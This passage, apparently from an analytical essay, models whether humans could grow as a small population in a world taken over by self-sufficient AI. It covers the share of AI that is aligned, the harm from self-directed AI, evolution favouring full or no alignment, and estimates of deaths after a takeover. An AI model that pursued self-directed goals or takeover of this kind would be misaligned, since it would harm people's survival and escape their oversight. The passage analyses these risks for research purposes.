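| Harm from self-directed activity | 0.2 | 1 | From 0.30 to −0.10 |
| Growth without AI | −0.48 | 0.1 | From −0.48 to 0.10 |

The aligned share affects the estimate slightly more than any other input that describes AI, but the number of children people would have without AI matters even more. At 1.3 children per woman, the whole range moves down to between −1.12 and 0.16, and humans need a helpful AI population just to keep their numbers steady. Much therefore depends on Lo and Zhao's assumption that the human population would grow without AI, which recent birth rates make doubtful.

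The limit of exposure does not need its own range here because it appears only in the products $Lb$ and $Lh$. Doubling it has the same effect as doubling both the benefit and the harm.

Measuring the harm could be more useful than measuring the aligned share, even though the aligned share is the most influential input. With $g$ at 0.1, the growth rate can be positive or negative at any aligned share between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the harm and the benefit. A single measurement could settle the sign only if it showed that the harm was below about 0.23. The rate would then be positive for every benefit and aligned share in the ranges.

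The calculation also assumes that evolution can produce a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour. Lo and Zhao find that evolution instead favours either full alignment or none if all the instances in a lineage act together, as the parts of one large system might. The human growth rate is then between 0.3 and 1.1 with full alignment, and between −0.9 and −0.1 with none. The size of the rate is more uncertain than before, but knowing which way AI had evolved would be enough to determine its sign.

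### Can anything stand in for an estimate?

Experts can give opinions about things nobody has observed, but Cotra and Lee disagree widely even about when a self-sufficient AI population might exist. Most forecasts also estimate something other than a growth rate. Greenblatt, for example, roughly guesses that half of all people would die on average after an AI takeover, which is a one-time loss. If the survivors then grew at 0.1 per generation, their invasion growth rate would be positive and their numbers would recover in about seven generations. The rate would be negative if a takeover killed nobody but left people having too few children to replace themselves.

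Asking experts about each input separately would be more useful, for example how many children people might have if they lived on transfers and had no prospect of paid work. Their answers would still be opinions, but a reader could see which one made the total pessimistic or optimistic.

The results of a simulation follow from its assumptions, but nobody knows which assumptions to make. In Lo and Zhao's random trials, 2.4 per cent of combinations had enough alignment. Changing only how the program drew values from the same ranges changed that share to 1.5 or 3.2 per cent, and making any one of four ranges more favourable raised it to between 5.5 and 20 per cent.

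Simulations are good at identifying which inputs deserve attention. The trials assumed that AI cannot recover from failures by itself. If its capacity to recover is only a tenth of humans' capacity to restore it, evolution favours no alignment at all in 95 per cent of the combinations. Even a crude measurement of AI's capacity to recover would therefore be valuable.

Horses are the most popular real example. Their average growth rate was negative while engines were replacing them. But horses were the established population and engines were the newcomer, so the decline shows that engines could spread and displace horses. The human invasion growth rate instead describes how a small human population would grow in a world where the newcomer has already taken over.

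The later history of horses is closer to that case. American horse numbers rose again in the second half of the twentieth century because more people wanted horses for riding and could afford the land and feed, even though engines were still just as good at pulling ploughs.

This makes the comparison with horses less gloomy than it first appears, but also limits its use. Horse populations fell and then rose mostly because of how many foals their owners chose to breed. We might learn something from them about humans whose numbers AI systems controlled, but we cannot use them to estimate a growth rate for people who decide for themselves how many children to have, and who may own property and take part in politics.

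### What would narrow the range?

Some of the missing inputs concern AI alone, so researchers could study them without waiting for a human generation to pass. One is how long AI systems can keep their own equipment running. An operator could let robots maintain an isolated data centre and record each time a person had to step in. The invasion test requires a self-sufficient resident, so it would remain inapplicable if people still had to step in often. AI systems would be closer to meeting that requirement if interventions fell towards zero, including in the factories that make the replacement parts.

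Another quantity to estimate is how often a failure disables a whole lineage at once. Lo and Zhao call this probability highly uncertain because there is no record of events that fit their definition, in which every instance that nobody restores is lost. A shared log of such failures would help. If they occur in 2 per cent of training and deployment cycles, researchers would need about 500 cycles to observe ten failures and estimate the probability to within about a third. That would take more than 12 years with 20 lineages going through two cycles a year each. The log should also record which systems people restored and how those systems had behaved, because the aligned share depends on how accurately humans reward the AI that helps them.

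AI's effect on births and deaths is harder to measure. Researchers could compare similar regions that adopt AI at different times. Suppose one region's exposure to AI is 5 per cent of its eventual limit, the aligned share is 0.3, and the benefit and harm are both 0.6. At full exposure, AI would lower the human growth rate by 0.24 per generation. If the effect is proportional to exposure, the current reduction is only 0.012, or about 0.025 fewer births per woman.

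Detecting a difference that small would take roughly 27,000 women in each region, which national birth registers could provide. Separating AI's effect from everything else that changes birth rates would be harder, because housing costs or a new childcare policy could easily shift births per woman by more than 0.025. The researchers would then have to multiply the result by 20 to predict what happens when AI is abundant, so an error of 0.01 births per woman in the comparison would become an error of 0.2 in the prediction.
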